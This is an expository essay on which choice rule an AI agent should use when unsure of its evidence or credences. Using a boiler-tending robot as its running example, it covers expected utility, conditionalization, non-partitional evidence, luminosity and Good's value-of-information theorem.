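# Which choice rule an AI agent should follow when it is unsure of its own evidence

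## What is a choice rule, and how can an agent be unsure of its own evidence?

A choice rule takes in an agent's beliefs, aims and options, and returns an act. Decision theory studies such rules. The orthodox rule, which philosophers and economists have worked out since the 1920s, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Textbooks on artificial intelligence teach the same rule for software agents. It is easy to apply when an agent knows what it believes and what it has just observed, but harder to apply and to defend when the agent is unsure of either.

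Suppose a robot looks after a gas boiler in a basement. When a detector on the wall picks up gas, it sends the robot a signal. A belief store in the robot's memory holds the robot's degrees of confidence as numbers between 0 and 1. A short program called the chooser reads the store and then either shuts the gas valve or leaves it open.

### The standard rule on one machine

In Leonard Savage's theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* (2015), a *state* is a feature of the world that the agent does not control and is uncertain about. In the boiler example, the two states are that the boiler has a leak and that it does not. An *act* is a function from states to outcomes. Shutting the valve leads to a cold house in either state, while leaving it open leads to a house full of gas if there is a leak and a warm house if there is not. *Utility* is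 a number for how good an outcome is.

| | leak | no leak |
|---|---|---|
| shut the valve | −2 | −2 |
| leave it open | −10 | 0 |

Only the relative spacing of these numbers matters. The −2 means that a cold house is exactly as good as a gamble with a 20% chance of the gas-filled house and an 80% chance of the warm one.

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Suppose that the store gives a leak credence 0.3. The *expected utility* of an act *a* is the average of its utilities over the states *s*, weighted by credence:

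EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) · u(*a*, *s*)

Shutting the valve scores −2. Leaving it open scores 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3, so the chooser shuts the valve. With these utilities, it shuts the valve whenever its credence in a leak is above 0.2.

The standard way to update credences on evidence is *conditionalization*. When an agent learns E, it sets its new credence in any hypothesis H to its old credence in H given E, which is P(H and E) / P(E). Suppose the detector signals in 90% of cases with a leak and 10% of cases without one. After a signal, the credence in a leak rises to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79, and the chooser shuts the valve. After silence, it falls to 0.03 / 0.66, or about 0.05, and the chooser leaves the valve open.

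One can also evaluate an agent's policy in advance. A *policy* specifies an act for each possible observation. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Policies*, gives the example of an agent that hears one of three weather forecasts and then decides whether to take an umbrella, so it has eight policies. The boiler robot has four. Always shutting the valve has an expected utility of −2, never shutting it −3, shutting it only after a signal −0.98, and shutting it only after silence −4.02. Shutting it only after a signal is therefore the best policy, and the robot also follows that policy if it conditionalizes and then maximises expected utility. This agreement depends on assumptions about the evidence, as does I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers expected utility.

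### Three ways of being unsure

The robot may doubt whether a reading is true. In that case, it is certain that the detector has signalled but unsure whether there is gas. The arithmetic above already accounts for this doubt, which is why the robot's credence after a signal is 0.79 and not the 1 that a perfect detector would justify.

Or the robot may be unsure which reading it received. Suppose the boiler has an old pressure dial, which the robot watches through a camera across the room. The needle is at 40, and the vision software can rule out every position except 39, 40 and 41. If the needle were at 41, the software would rule out every position except 40, 41 and 42. Since the robot cannot rule out that the needle is at 41, it also cannot rule out that it has this other evidence. It therefore has no observation that it can be sure it made and could then conditionalize on.

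Third, the robot may be unsure what credences it holds. The store contains 0.3 for a leak, but it may also contain only 0.5 for the proposition that the robot's credence in a leak is 0.3. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a human case in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*: Jane has credence ½ that it will rain, but only credence ½ that this is her credence. They think everyone is in her position to some degree, since nobody can tell apart two credences that differ only at the ninth decimal place. An agent can also be unsure what it wants and what it is able to do. In their example of the latter, a man bends down for a $100 bill, sure that picking it up is among his options, but his back gives out on the way. They call the agent's actual credences, utilities and available acts together its *decision situation*, and hold that people are uncertain about all three.

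Much formal work assumes that agents never have this third kind of doubt. According to *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection*, an agent in the standard models of epistemic game theory that believes something with probability *p* is always certain that it does.

### Evidence as a function of the state

To model the second kind of doubt, let E(*w*) be the set of states that the agent's evidence leaves open when the true state is *w*. In *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, the economist Geanakoplos (2021) uses such a function to represent errors in information processing. For example, suppose the boiler's detector is now perfect, so that it signals whenever there is a leak and at no other time.

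If the robot's software registers both the signal and its absence, then E(leak) = {leak} and E(no leak) = {no leak}. This evidence is *partitional*, meaning that each state belongs to its own evidence set, and any two evidence sets are either identical or share no members. An agent with partitional evidence can work out from that evidence which evidence it has.

Now suppose that the programmer wrote a routine for when a signal arrives but none for when no signal arrives. The robot still learns of a leak when there is one, but when there is none, its software does nothing and its beliefs don't change. So E(leak) = {leak}, but E(no leak) = {leak, no leak}. These sets overlap but are not identical, so the evidence is non-partitional. Geanakoplos gives an example with the same structure, in which scientists would notice gamma rays from a decaying ozone layer but would never notice their absence.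 He also finds this structure in mathematics, where a proof shows that a theorem is true but the lack of a proof leaves open whether it is true.

An ideal reasoner would object that the detector's silence shows there is no leak, since a leak would have triggered a signal. That is correct, and it amounts to replacing E(*w*) with the set of states in which the agent would have had the same evidence. The boiler robot cannot make this inference, because the silence never enters its beliefs. Without a signal, its store still holds a leak probability of 0.3, so the chooser shuts the valve. It also shuts the valve after a signal. The house is therefore cold in both states, for an expected utility of −2, even though the detector is flawless. Shutting the valve only after a signal would have scored −0.6.

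Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, gives a reason to think that the problem is not limited to bad programming. The propositions that an agent might learn need not exclude one another. They might include both "there is gas" and "there is gas and it comes from the valve", and it is hard to see why a rational agent could not regard each as possibly the whole of what it is about to learn. Schoenfield also proves that an agent's possible evidence is partitional, and certain to be true, if and only if, for each proposition that it might learn, the agent is certain that it will learn that proposition just in case the proposition is true. The robot with the unnoticed silence fails this test because the trivial proposition that it learns in the silent case is true in both states, but is the whole of what it learns in only one.

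The pressure dial fails it more thoroughly. The dial is a version of an example in *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson 2013), in which someone looks from a distance at a clock with one hand and no marks. Suppose the viewer can exclude only those positions more than *h* steps from the true one. Her evidence is then a set of 2*h* + 1 positions with the true one in the middle, so each position gives her different evidence. If all positions were equally probable beforehand, the probability on her evidence that this is her evidence is 1 / (2*h* + 1). For the robot, with *h* = 1, that is one third. With finer steps and *h* = 50, it is below 1%. Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what she knows. Many philosophers reject this, but the calculation holds on any account on which a look at the clock leaves a symmetrical range of positions open.

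### Luminosity

One might respond that an agent can be unsure what a dial shows but not what is in its own mind. Descartes thought that the mind, considered as a thinking thing, must be aware of everything in it. Williamson calls a condition *luminous* if the agent is in a position to know that it holds whenever it does, so on Descartes's view thoughts are luminous. Berker's *Luminosity Regained* (2008) makes explicit that the definition covers every case, where a case is a possible world with a designated subject and time, so a single exception refutes a claim of luminosity.

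Williamson argues that mental states in general have such exceptions. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, sets out the argument using the example of feeling cold. Someone feels cold at dawn but not at noon. She attends to her feeling all morning, but she warms up so slowly that she cannot tell her feeling at one moment from her feeling at the next.

1. Suppose that feeling cold is luminous. Then at dawn, when she feels cold, she knows that she does.
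2. Knowledge has to be safe from error in very similar cases. So if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold at the next.
3. By luminosity again, she then knows it at that next moment, and so feels cold at the one after.
4. Repeating the last two steps carries her to noon feeling cold, which contradicts the description of the morning.

Either luminosity or the safety requirement has to go, and Williamson keeps safety.

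Most critics attack the second step. It assumes, roughly, that a person who believes she is cold would be disposed to go on believing it a moment later, even if the feeling had just stopped. Several philosophers reply that for someone who attends closely, the feeling and the belief may be so tied together that they end at the same instant, in which case her last belief that she is cold is not true merely by luck. De Rizzo defends such a reply for beliefs about one's own beliefs, on the ground that degrees of confidence constitute belief. He also shows that a related argument of Williamson's against the luminosity of knowledge does not carry over to belief. In that argument, a man looking at a tree 666 inches tall ends up knowing that it is not 666 inches tall, which is impossible. If he only ends up believing it, he is mistaken, but there is no contradiction.

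I find it hard to see that a theory of choice has to wait for this dispute to end.

Isaacs and Levinstein need only agents that are sometimes uncertain of their own credences, not a general theorem. To rule out such agents, the link between state and belief would have to make agents certain of every credence, in snap judgments as well as careful ones. Even then, the man with the bad back would still be mistaken about his options. For a machine, luminosity depends partly on design. An engineer could wire a robot so that a single bit of memory both constitutes some condition and records it, and Williamson's second step would fail for that bit. But a record of every number in the belief store is a further set of numbers, and the robot may be uncertain of those.

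### What a program can read and what an agent can know

In the earlier example, the robot's memory holds a credence of 0.3 that there is a leak, along with a credence of only 0.5 that the memory holds 0.3 for a leak. The chooser shuts the valve if the stored number for a leak is larger than 0.2. The robot's beliefs about that entry don't affect the result, because the comparison requires only a connection between the memory and the chooser, not a belief about what the memory contains.

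An *input* is a quantity that an agent's choice can depend on, whether or not the agent is certain of its value. Expected utility maximisation already relies on such inputs, since it uses the agent's credences without requiring the agent to be certain of them. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that a decision theory can respond to more information about the agent's situation than the agent is aware of, and their self-confident rule uses this extra information. They illustrate the point with a robot, Hal, whose builder lacks the materials to make him certain of his own credences but can still give him any function from those credences to acts.

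Evidence can be an input in the same way. For Geanakoplos, an optimal plan must prescribe the same act in any two states where the agent's evidence is the same, and each act must maximise expected utility when the agent takes that evidence at face value. If the boiler robot had started with a credence of 0.1 in a leak, it would have shut the valve after a signal and left it open after a silence it didn't notice. Its behaviour would then have matched the true state perfectly, even though in the silent state it would still have thought a leak possible. Geanakoplos adds that an agent that knew its own plan, and which act the plan now prescribed, could infer something about the state from that act and might then no longer want to follow the plan.

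Isaacs and Levinstein use height to raise the question of which quantities a choice rule may take as inputs. If a rule may treat an agent as certain of her actual credences, why not also of her actual height? They answer that credences, utilities and available acts belong to the standard apparatus of decision theory, and height does not. But they add that a rule that uses height might be a good idea for an agent whose acts can be made sensitive to her height.

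The choice of inputs can change which rule is best. Suppose that someone sometimes unplugs the boiler's perfect detector, independently of whether there is a leak. The store then holds 0.3 both when the detector is unplugged, where shutting the valve is better, and when the detector is working but its silence has gone unnoticed, where leaving the valve open is better. A chooser that reads only the store must do the same thing in both situations. With the utilities above, it does better to leave the valve open at 0.3 as long as the detector is unplugged less than about 58% of the time, even though shutting the valve maximises expected utility by the stored credence. A chooser that also reads whether the detector has power can choose the better act in each situation. So for any such agent, we need to ask which function from its inputs to its acts is best, and whether the answer changes when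 the list of inputs does.

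## When does updating on evidence and then maximising expected utility give the best policy?

For a fixed input, the best policy assigns to each value of the input the act with the highest expected utility given that value. If the input is the agent's evidence and the evidence is partitional, the agent carries out this policy by conditionalizing and then maximising expected utility.

### Choosing an act for each value of the input

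Let I be an input that takes the value I(*s*) in state *s*, and let π be a policy. In state *s*, an agent that follows π performs the act π(I(*s*)), so the policy's expected utility is

EU(π) = Σₛ P(*s*) · u(π(I(*s*)), *s*)

Every state gives I exactly one value. We can therefore sort the states into groups, one for each value *i*, and add up each group separately. Within a group, the policy prescribes the same act, π(*i*), in every state. Let C(*a*, *i*) be the contribution of act *a* in that group, meaning the sum of P(*s*) · u(*a*, *s*) over the states where I(*s*) = *i*. Then

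EU(π) = Σᵢ C(π(*i*), *i*)

Each term depends only on the act the policy prescribes for one value of I, so the best policy picks, for each *i*, the act with the largest contribution. Dividing C(*a*, *i*) by the probability that I = *i* gives the expected utility of *a* given that I = *i*. That probability is the same for every act, so the act with the largest contribution also has the highest conditional expected utility.

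The boiler robot's detector signals in 90% of cases with a leak and 10% of cases without one. Whether there is a leak does not determine whether the detector signals, so we split each of the two states, leak and no leak, in two. A leak with a signal has probability 0.27, a leak without a signal 0.03, a signal without a leak 0.07, and neither 0.63.

| | signal | silence | total |
|---|---|---|---|
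| shut the valve | −0.68 | −1.32 | −2.00 |
| leave it open | −2.70 | −0.30 | −3.00 |

Each of the robot's four policies combines one entry from the signal column with one from the silence column. The best entries are −0.68 for signal and −0.30 for silence, so the best policy is to shut the valve only after a signal, for a total of −0.98.

Working column by column also takes much less computation. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (section *Expected Utility of a Policy*) gives the number of policies for a yes-or-no decision that depends on *n* yes-or-no observations as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. For ten observations, that number has 309 digits, but there are only 1,024 columns. An agent that has already made its observations needs to work out only the column it is in.

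When the input I is the agent's evidence, the group of states for a possible evidence set E contains the states in which the agent has that evidence. If the evidence is partitional, these are exactly the states in E, because the agent has evidence E whenever E is true. An act's expected utility given that the agent's evidence is E then equals its expected utility given E, which is what a conditionalizing agent calculates.

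### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility. Suppose that an agent can either choose now or first learn which member of a partition E₁, E₂, … is true. Good's theorem is the inequality

Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxₐ EU(*a* | Eₖ) ≥ maxₐ EU(*a*)

The left side is the expected utility of learning first, and the right side is that of choosing now. To prove the inequality, let *b* be the best act to choose now. The policy of performing *b* whatever the evidence is has expected utility EU(*b*). In each column, the best act for that column contributes at least as much as *b* does. Adding up the columns gives the inequality.

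In the boiler table, the left side is the sum of the largest entry in each column, −0.98. The right side is the larger of the two row totals, −2. The difference, 1.02, is the *value of information*, the expected gain from learning something before choosing. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the theorem to tax policy. If a government applies in each US state the tax regime that yields the highest income there, total national income will be at least as high as under any uniform regime.

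The gain can be zero. Suppose the detector were much worse, signalling in 60% of cases with a leak and 40% of cases without. The robot's credence in a leak would rise to 0.39 after a signal and fall to 0.22 after silence. Both are above 0.2, so the robot would shut the valve either way. In general, the gain is positive unless some single act is best in every column that has positive probability. Isaacs and Levinstein say there is a gain whenever the best available expected utility in some column differs from the best available now, but this condition is slightly too loose. If the robot starts with a credence of 0.1 and the evidence is equally likely to move it to 0.05 or 0.15, the best expected utility changes from −1 to −0.5 or −1.5, but the robot leaves the valve open in every case and gains nothing.

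*The Value of Knowledge* (Skyrms 1990) gives a geometrical version of the proof, using a graph of the best act's expected utility against the credence *p* in a leak. For the robot, this utility is the larger of −2 and −10*p*, so the graph falls in a straight line from 0 at *p* = 0 to −2 at *p* = 0.2, then stays flat. The graph is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. The good detector moves the credence from 0.3 to either 0.05 or 0.79, and the expected utility of learning first is the height at 0.3 of the line joining the graph's points at those two credences. With the poor detector, both points lie on the flat part, so the line and the graph coincide.

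Frank Ramsey had drawn much the same diagram in an unpublished note in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who compared the expected gains of a bettor with more and with less information over a series of bets. Good was answering A. J. Ayer's challenge to the view that a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. On that view, a horse can have one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it and another given that fact plus many others, and both are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the second. Good answered that a person who will act on one of the two should expect, before learning the extra facts, to do at least as well with the second.

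Torsell points out that Ayer was asking about evidence a person already has, while the theorem concerns evidence she could go and get. Good replied that consulting one's own records is also an observation. This reply suits machines, for which reading from memory is a separate operation. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves the same inequality for an agent that acts repeatedly and uses a larger or smaller set of its past observations. The proof again relies on the fact that the best act given the smaller set is still available given the larger one.

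### Which credences to act on

The inequality in Good's theorem doesn't require anyone to learn anything, although people usually describe the theorem as a result about learning. Isaacs and Levinstein read it as a comparison of credences for making a decision. By her present credences, an agent should expect that she would choose at least as well using her credences conditional on the true member of a partition as using her present ones. This holds even if she never learns which member is true.

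An engineer could run a wire from the detector to the valve, so that a signal shuts it and silence leaves it open. The robot's credence in a leak would stay at 0.3, but the expected utility would be −0.98, just as if the robot had updated on the detector's output. Ahmed and Salow describe a bettor who programs a computer to place her bet depending on what a coin is made of, which she may never learn herself. They defend a principle they call *Conditionality*: a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to any question when she can freely do so. She may choose any form of dependence, including doing the same thing whatever the answer, so she keeps all her original options, and adding options cannot lower the value of the best one. This argument needs only preferences that can be represented by assigning a number to each act, so it does not depend on expected utility.

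For an agent that looks and then decides, Good's theorem therefore requires both that the best policy is at least as good as choosing now and that the agent carries out that policy by looking, updating and choosing. Most of the theorem's contested assumptions concern the second requirement.

### What the theorem assumes

Partitional evidence lets us replace "the agent has evidence E" with "E is true". In the earlier case of the perfect detector and the robot that does not register silence, the robot's possible evidence sets are {leak} and {leak, no leak}. Their prior probabilities are 0.3 and 1, which sum to 1.3, so the left side of Good's inequality is no longer an average. The detector is useless but harmless to this robot. With other non-partitional evidence, an agent that conditionalizes can expect to do worse than if it had not looked. A partition is sufficient but not necessary for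 Good's result. Ahmed and Salow credit Geanakoplos and Kevin Dorst with weaker conditions under which looking still does no harm.

The derivation gives each state the same probability under every policy. This assumes act-state independence, which means that the choice of act neither changes nor indicates which state holds. Ordinary effects of the act on later events cause little trouble. If shutting the valve sometimes bursts a pipe, we can use the probability of a burst given both the reading and the act, and still choose the best act for each reading separately. We can no longer do so if the act prescribed for one reading affects the probability of another reading, as can happen when someone predicts the agent's policy. Skyrms shows that the theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which weights outcomes by their probability given the act, when the act indicates the state without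 affecting it. He proves a version for causal decision theory, which considers only what the act would bring about, but Isaacs and Levinstein mention that some philosophers think followers of that theory will also sometimes pay to avoid information.

Both sides of the inequality must also involve the same acts with the same utilities. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, takes "cost-free" to mean that learning changes the agent's credences but not its options or its utility function. A fee is easy to include. The boiler robot should pay at most 1.02 for its detector's reading. Side effects can be harder to notice. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Other people may also respond to the agent being better informed. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, cite the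 economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed in 1971 that such responses can leave people worse off.

The theorem also does not imply that an agent should keep gathering information for as long as it is free. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and postpone its decision. If it always does so, it never acts. Each delay looks harmless by the theorem, but the theorem compares choosing now with choosing after learning, and this agent never chooses.

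Adding up the columns uses one probability function throughout, so it matters that the agent's probabilities are precise. Some agents instead have a range of probabilities and judge each act by its lowest expected utility over that range. Suppose the robot's credence in a leak is exactly 0.15, so that leaving the valve open has an expected utility of −1.5. A lamp's colour depends on a hidden switch and on whether there is a leak. When the switch is up, the lamp is red if there is a leak and green if there is not. When the switch is down, the colours are reversed. The switch's position is independent of whether there is a leak, and the robot knows only that the probability of its being up is between 0.1 and 0.9.

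Whether the lamp is red or green, the probability of a leak may be anything from 0.02 to 0.61, so the expected utility of leaving the valve open could now be as low as about −6.1. The robot therefore shuts the valve whatever colour it sees, for a utility of −2, though it would have had an expected utility of −1.5 if it had not looked. Its worst case after red is that the switch is up with probability 0.9, and after green that this probability is 0.1. No single probability function in its range includes both worst cases, so the robot's judgments after red and after green can't be combined into a judgment about the whole policy.

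The robot could avoid this loss by deciding before it looks that it will ignore the lamp. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that, for this kind of worst-case rule, free information never has negative value if policies that ignore the signal are available, but can have negative value if the agent has to act on the signal. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), prefer decision theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over those that, like the robot's rule, require the agent to avoid it. Agents with precise probabilities face a similar problem if they dislike risk in ways expected utility does not allow. In Ahmed and Salow's tax comparison, a government that also cares about equality between States can no longer find the best national scheme by optimising one State at a time.

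Finally, the agent has to be certain that it will conditionalize on what it learns and then choose the best act. Otherwise the left side of the inequality is the value of a policy that it may not carry out. Skyrms describes a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of what he observes, and another character who updates correctly but then always picks the worst act. Both may have good reason not to look at the evidence. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that mere uncertainty about how one will update can make it irrational to accept free and relevant information.

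### Uncertain evidence

An agent can be certain about how it updates without being certain about what it has observed. For example, someone who glances at a cloth in dim light may raise her credence that it is green to 0.7 without becoming certain of anything. Richard Jeffrey devised an updating rule for such cases, and *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's theorem to that rule.

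Skyrms goes further and assumes nothing about what prompts the change of belief. He requires only what he calls condition M. Let *p*\* be any credence function the agent might end up with. Condition M holds if the agent's present credence in any proposition *q*, given that it will end up with *p*\*, is *p*\*(*q*). Roughly, the agent now trusts whatever credences it will have later. Ulysses does not meet this condition before he hears the sirens. He expects their song to make him doubt that the rocks are dangerous, but he does not regard that future doubt as a reason to think the rocks are safe.

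The derivation at the start of this section shows why condition M is enough. Let the input be the agent's final credences. Its possible values partition the states, because the agent ends up with exactly one credence function in each state. Condition M then ensures that maximising expected utility by those credences picks the best act for that value of the input.

The robot that misses silences fails condition M when someone sometimes unplugs its perfect detector. If the detector is unplugged half the time, the store holds 0.3 in 85% of all cases, and in 15% of all cases it holds 0.3 and there is a leak. The probability of a leak given that the store holds 0.3 is therefore 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18. That is below the threshold of 0.2, so a chooser that reads only the store does better to leave the valve open when the store holds 0.3.

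## Should the agent update on its evidence, or on the fact that it received that evidence?

Updating on the fact that it received some evidence never gives an agent lower expected utility, judged in advance, than updating on the evidence itself. The two rules give the same credences when the evidence is partitional, but otherwise an agent that conditionalizes on its evidence can have lower expected utility than one that never looks at it. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives a rational agent reason to abandon conditionalization.

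### A bet on the pressure

Suppose the boiler is off and the robot must decide whether to start it. The pressure is low (state 1), normal (state 2) or high (state 3), each with probability 1/3. Starting the boiler gains 3 if the pressure is normal and loses 2 otherwise, while leaving it off is worth 0. The robot therefore starts the boiler if its credence in normal pressure is above 0.4.

The boiler has two lamps. The left lamp is lit unless the pressure is high, and the right lamp is lit unless the pressure is low. The robot's software registers lit lamps but not dark ones. When the pressure is low, the robot registers only the left lamp, which rules out high pressure, so E(1) = {1, 2}. When it is normal, the robot registers both lamps, so E(2) = {2}. When it is high, the robot registers only the right lamp, so E(3) = {2, 3}.

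If the robot doesn't look at the lamps, starting the boiler has an expected utility of 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × (−2) = −1/3. The robot leaves it off and gets 0.

Now suppose the robot looks and conditionalizes on E. In states 1 and 3, its credence in normal pressure rises to 1/2, so starting the boiler has an expected utility of 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × (−2) = 0.5. In state 2, it is certain that the pressure is normal. It therefore starts the boiler whatever the pressure is. Before looking, the expected utility of doing this is −1/3, so the robot should be willing to give up as much as 1/3 of a unit of utility to have someone cover the lamps.

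Under *conditioning on receipt*, an agent that learns E updates on the proposition that E is what it learned. The robot has evidence {1, 2} only in state 1, so that evidence makes it certain that the pressure is low. Likewise, {2} makes it certain that the pressure is normal, and {2, 3} that it is high, so it starts the boiler only in state 2.

| | low | normal | high | expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
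| does not look | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| conditionalizes on E | −2 | 3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| conditions on receipt | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The conditionalizing robot's arithmetic is correct. Given that the pressure is low or normal, the probability that it is normal is 1/2. But state 2 belongs to all three evidence sets. Weighted by the prior, starting the boiler contributes 1/3 over the states in {1, 2}, 1 over {2}, and 1/3 over {2, 3}. These contributions add up to 5/3, while the true expected utility of always starting is −1/3. The sum is too high by 2 because it counts the gain in state 2, which is worth 1/3 × 3 = 1, three times instead of once.

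The propositions "my evidence is {1, 2}", "my evidence is {2}" and "my evidence is {2, 3}" cannot overlap, even though the sets do. An agent's total evidence in a state is a single set, so exactly one such proposition is true there. Because these propositions always form a partition, we can again find the best policy one column at a time, with the evidence as the input. An agent that conditions on having received its evidence and then maximises expected utility carries out that policy.

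In the familiar Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks door 1 of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host knows where the car is and opens one of the other doors to show a goat, choosing at random if both hide goats. If he opens door 3, conditionalizing on "the car is not behind door 3" gives a credence of 1/2 that the car is behind door 1. But if the car is behind door 1, it is also not behind door 2, and the contestant could have learned that instead. The host therefore opens door 3 only half the time if the car is behind door 1, but always if it is behind door 2. Conditionalizing on having learned that the car is not behind door 3 takes this into account and gives door 1 a credence of 1/3, so the contestant should switch.

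### Accuracy

The boiler example concerns a single decision. Schoenfield reaches the same rule without considering decisions, by asking which way of updating an agent should expect to make its credences most accurate.

An accuracy measure A(*c*, *s*) scores credences *c* in state *s*. It is *strictly proper* if every probability function assigns itself a higher expected score than it assigns any other credence function. Squared error with its sign reversed is an example. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that conditionalizing on one's evidence has the highest expected accuracy by any strictly proper measure. Their proof assumes that the evidence is partitional. Nielsen (2021) proves a related theorem under the same assumption in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, but concedes that the assumption is not really defensible and that later work should relax it.

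Schoenfield drops the assumption. Let L(X) be the proposition that X is the whole of what the agent learns, and let U be an update procedure, which assigns a credence function U(X) to each X that the agent might learn. The expected accuracy of U is

EA(U) = Σ_X Σ_{*s* in L(X)} P(*s*) · A(U(X), *s*)

The inner sum covers the states in which the agent learns X, and the agent adopts the same credences in all of them. Dividing that sum by the probability of L(X) gives the expected accuracy of U(X) according to P(· | L(X)). Since the measure is strictly proper, this is highest when U(X) is P(· | L(X)), so the agent should condition on L(X). The argument has the same form as the one for choosing acts column by column, with credence functions as the acts and accuracy as the utility. Conditioning on X would be right if the inner sum covered the states in which X is true, but the states in which X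 is true and the states in which the agent learns X are the same only when the evidence is partitional.

For the robot with the lamps, the expected squared error of its credence in normal pressure is 2/9 if it doesn't look, 1/6 if it conditionalizes on E, and 0 if it conditions on receipt. By this measure, conditionalizing is better than not looking, even though it leads the robot into a losing bet. Squared error in effect averages over bets at all possible odds, while the decision about the boiler depends only on whether the credence is above 0.4. In states 1 and 3, conditionalizing moves the credence to the wrong side of 0.4. Higher expected accuracy by one measure therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions.

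Conditioning on a proposition makes the agent certain of it, so Schoenfield's theorem implies that if rational updating maximises expected accuracy, anyone who learns X must become certain that she learned X. Many philosophers dislike this consequence. It resembles the *KK principle*, on which anyone who knows something is in a position to know that she knows it, and Williamson's argument against luminosity also counts against KK. Schoenfield's requirement is weaker in one respect. KK can be applied repeatedly, so anyone who knows X is also in a position to know that she knows that she knows X, and so on. Schoenfield's principle applies only once, because she separates what the world supplies to an agent from what the agent works out from it. The principle requires the agent to be certain that she received X, but that certainty doesn't count as further input from the world.

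The requirement still applies even if evidence is always partitional. In that case, the agent is certain in advance that it will learn X if and only if X is true, so conditionalizing on X also makes it certain that it learned X.

To make evidence partitional by describing it more carefully, we would have to assume that people learn only about their own experience and learn every learnable truth about it. Schoenfield discusses someone who turns on a radio and may learn that it is raining in Singapore. It might be raining there even if she hears only static. We could instead say she learns that she has an experience as of a reporter saying that it is raining. But her experience might also include the reporter's British accent and a slight pause before "Singapore", and she might not notice either. Schoenfield adds that small children learn things about the world before they have the concepts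 to describe their own experience.

Her result also extends beyond learned propositions. If some set of facts determines which credences are rational for an agent, and rational credences maximise expected accuracy, then a rational agent is certain of those facts exactly when they hold. For example, suppose someone glances at a cloth in dim light and changes her credence that it is green. The most accurate procedure is to condition on the proposition that her credence changed in this way, which Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence doesn't do. Schoenfield concludes that anyone who accepts accuracy as the standard of rational updating must also accept that a rational agent is infallible about some class of facts. She doesn't defend the standard itself.

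The boiler argument does not have that consequence, because it requires only that the robot act as if it were certain of what it received. It does not settle what the robot should believe.

### When evidence taken at face value does no harm

The robot with the unnoticed silence also had non-partitional evidence, but its detector never made it do worse. Geanakoplos, in the paper on information processing errors that he first circulated in 1989, works out exactly when an agent can take such evidence at face value without loss. The evidence has to meet three conditions:

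- **Reflexive.** The true state is always among those that the evidence leaves open: *w* is in E(*w*).
- **Transitive.** If *v* is in E(*w*), then E(*v*) is contained in E(*w*). So if the agent can rule out a state in *w*, it could also rule it out in any state that it leaves open in *w*.
- **Nested.** Any two evidence sets either share no members, or one contains the other.

If all three conditions hold, an agent that conditionalizes on E does at least as well as it would with no evidence, or with any partition coarser than E. If any condition fails, there are probabilities, acts and utilities for which it does strictly worse.

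To see why these conditions are enough, we can start with an agent that performs the same act in every state, the one that is best without evidence. The largest evidence sets that leave out at least one state don't overlap, so we can replace the act within each set with the best act for that set without lowering expected utility. We then do the same with the next largest sets inside these, and continue until none are left. Each state now has the act that the agent would choose on the evidence it has there, and expected utility is no lower than at the start.

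The procedure fails with the two lamps. The evidence is reflexive, and it is transitive because {2} is contained in both of the other sets. But it is not nested, because {1, 2} and {2, 3} share state 2 and neither contains the other. Changing the act on {1, 2} and then on {2, 3} would count the gain in state 2 twice. Geanakoplos uses the same three sets with different numbers. In his example, the outer states have probability 2/7 each and the middle one 3/7. The bet is for even stakes, and the agent always accepts it, for an expected loss of 1/7.

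Suppose we repair the robot so that it registers whether the left lamp is lit or dark, but still registers the right lamp only when it is lit. In state 3 it now sees that the left lamp is dark, so E(3) = {3}. The other two evidence sets stay the same, and the three sets are nested. The robot still starts the boiler by mistake in state 1 but leaves it off in state 3, and its expected utility is 1/3. Geanakoplos interprets nestedness to mean that an agent may remember more or fewer reports, but always remembers them in the same order. The repaired robot always registers the left lamp and sometimes the right one as well. Before the repair, it registered only the left lamp in one state and only the right lamp in another.

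The robot does much worse with the pressure dial than with the lamps. Its evidence from the dial always leaves open the true position and its two neighbours, so that evidence is neither transitive nor nested. Ignoring the ends of the dial, suppose all positions are equally probable and someone offers the robot a bet at even stakes on whether the position is odd or even. With the needle at 40, the open positions are 39, 40 and 41. Two of them are odd, so the robot bets on odd. With the needle at 41, two are even, so it bets on even. It loses every time, whereas it would have won half its bets if it had chosen without looking.

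### Trusting one's later credences

Geanakoplos assumes that the agent updates a single prior on sets of states. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask more generally when someone should prefer to base her decisions on credences other than her present ones. These might be an adviser's credences, or her own after she looks at some evidence. She *values* them if, for every decision, she expects to do at least as well by acting on them as by acting on her present ones.

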